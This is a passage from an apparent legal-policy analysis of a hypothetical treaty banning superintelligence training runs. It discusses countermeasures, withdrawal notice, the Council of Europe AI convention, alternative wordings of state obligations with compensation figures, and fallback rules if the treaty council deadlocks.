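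The negotiators could keep most of the deterrent without the legal risk. The treaty can validly let the parties impose trade bans on each other, freeze each other's assets and perhaps disrupt a training run by cyber means short of force. It can also set easier terms for these measures than the general law sets for countermeasures. For anything more, the council could go to the Security Council, but this wouldn't work against the United States or China because each has a veto there.

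### Leaving the treaty

State A could also try to escape its obligations by withdrawing. It would still owe reparation for earlier breaches, but it would be free to train again once its notice period ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. The superintelligence draft requires 12 months, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find anything comparable in earlier withdrawal clauses.

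The notice period should be long enough for the other parties to react before the departing state can build what it needs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier datacenter and about 4 months as the fastest completed buildout of a frontier facility. Ninety days' notice would give the other parties little time even if State A started from nothing, and it would be useless if State A already had the chips. The paper leaves open what should happen if the other parties think a withdrawal violates the treaty.

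### The Council of Europe's light touch

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has much weaker mechanisms. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU isn't a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and no other ratifications by late October, so the convention was not yet in force.

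*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI, but finds no obligation in it directed at general-purpose models such as Helix's. The treaty generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would hardly apply to the training run. It also excludes national defence and doesn't require parties to apply it to work that protects their national security.

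If a party breaks the convention, the others can discuss it at a conference of the parties, which is supposed to help with "friendly settlement". Otherwise the parties negotiate or choose another peaceful method. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party reports on what it has done. No council can order anything, and no clause provides for payment between states.

The convention has almost no special rules that could displace the general law under Article 55, so the ordinary rules on cessation, reparation and countermeasures would apply in full. A stronger treaty might leave injured states with less of that law. A breach would be difficult to find, however, because a party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies not acting for public authorities but may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies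 directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". A court would find it easier to hold Norway to its declaration than to hold Ukraine to its promise.

### Three ways to word the cap

How much State A owes may depend on a single verb in the treaty. The table applies three possible wordings to Helix's training and publication. It assumes, as before, that the criminals' acts don't break the chain of causation, and that an inattentive ministry would have had a 60 percent chance of success if it had acted in time. In the last column, Helix hides everything from a ministry that takes all reasonable care.

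| Each party... | Ministry gave the order | Ministry ignored two warnings | Ministry was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shall not" train or publish | Breach: $250 million | No breach of this clause | No breach |
| "shall ensure" that nobody under its jurisdiction does | Breach: $250 million | Breach: nothing, $150 million or $250 million, depending on the causal test | Probably no breach |
| "shall take appropriate measures" to stop it | Breach: $250 million | Probably a breach, with the same range of compensation | No breach |

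"Shall not" is the clearest wording if the state itself is behind the run. It doesn't cover a company that acts alone, because the company's conduct isn't the state's. State B would then have to find another source for a duty to prevent the run.

"Shall ensure" closes that gap, but courts may read it as a duty to make an effort, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber did. If the negotiators want State A to be responsible for the result, they should add "whatever care it has taken". State A would then owe $250 million in every column.

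A duty to take "appropriate measures" is stronger than it sounds against a government that does nothing. The convention that protects embassies requires the host state to take "all appropriate steps", and in the Tehran embassy case the International Court of Justice readily found that Iran had breached this duty. The wording is much less useful when a government has made some small effort. If State A had answered the warnings with a stern letter and a $10,000 fine, its lawyers could have argued at length that this response was appropriate.

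The best clause would combine "shall not" with "shall ensure" and add a duty, modelled on space law, to pay for damage. It should also specify which state is responsible for Helix. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. Their research ban is meant to make each state responsible for stopping the part that happens on its own territory.

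### If the treaty's procedure fails

Suppose the treaty allows only its council to authorise retaliation, and the council never decides because State A's allies stay away, leaving it without a quorum. State B has then given up its general right to take countermeasures and received nothing in return.

In 2006, a study group of the International Law Commission concluded that the general law applies again if a special regime fails, meaning it has no reasonable prospect of achieving what the parties created it to do. The signs might include institutions that don't do their job or persistent non-compliance. Whether a regime has failed depends above all on how one interprets its founding treaty.

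The danger is that an impatient government will call any delay a failure. States accept a central procedure largely to stop each other from retaliating on their own judgment, so it is worth little if they can abandon it whenever they are losing. A council that investigates for three months and finds no violation hasn't failed. But State A shouldn't be able to block the council and then rely on the council's exclusive powers.

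The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body couldn't hear. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate in that situation without the WTO's permission, if the other side refuses an alternative form of appeal. The EU would presumably have to defend such retaliation under the general law of countermeasures, and the other side would reply that WTO members had agreed not to rely on that law.

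State B may not have to prove that the treaty's own remedies failed before it claims compensation. If the treaty has no procedure for claims between states, the general law on reparation has applied all along.

The negotiators could require an injured party to wait 30 days for the council's decision on countermeasures, after which it may use its ordinary rights if the council hasn't decided. They could also bar the accused state from voting and count its allies as present if they stay away. Thirty days is probably too long for a training run already under way, so the treaty should let the agency's director order a temporary halt on the first day.
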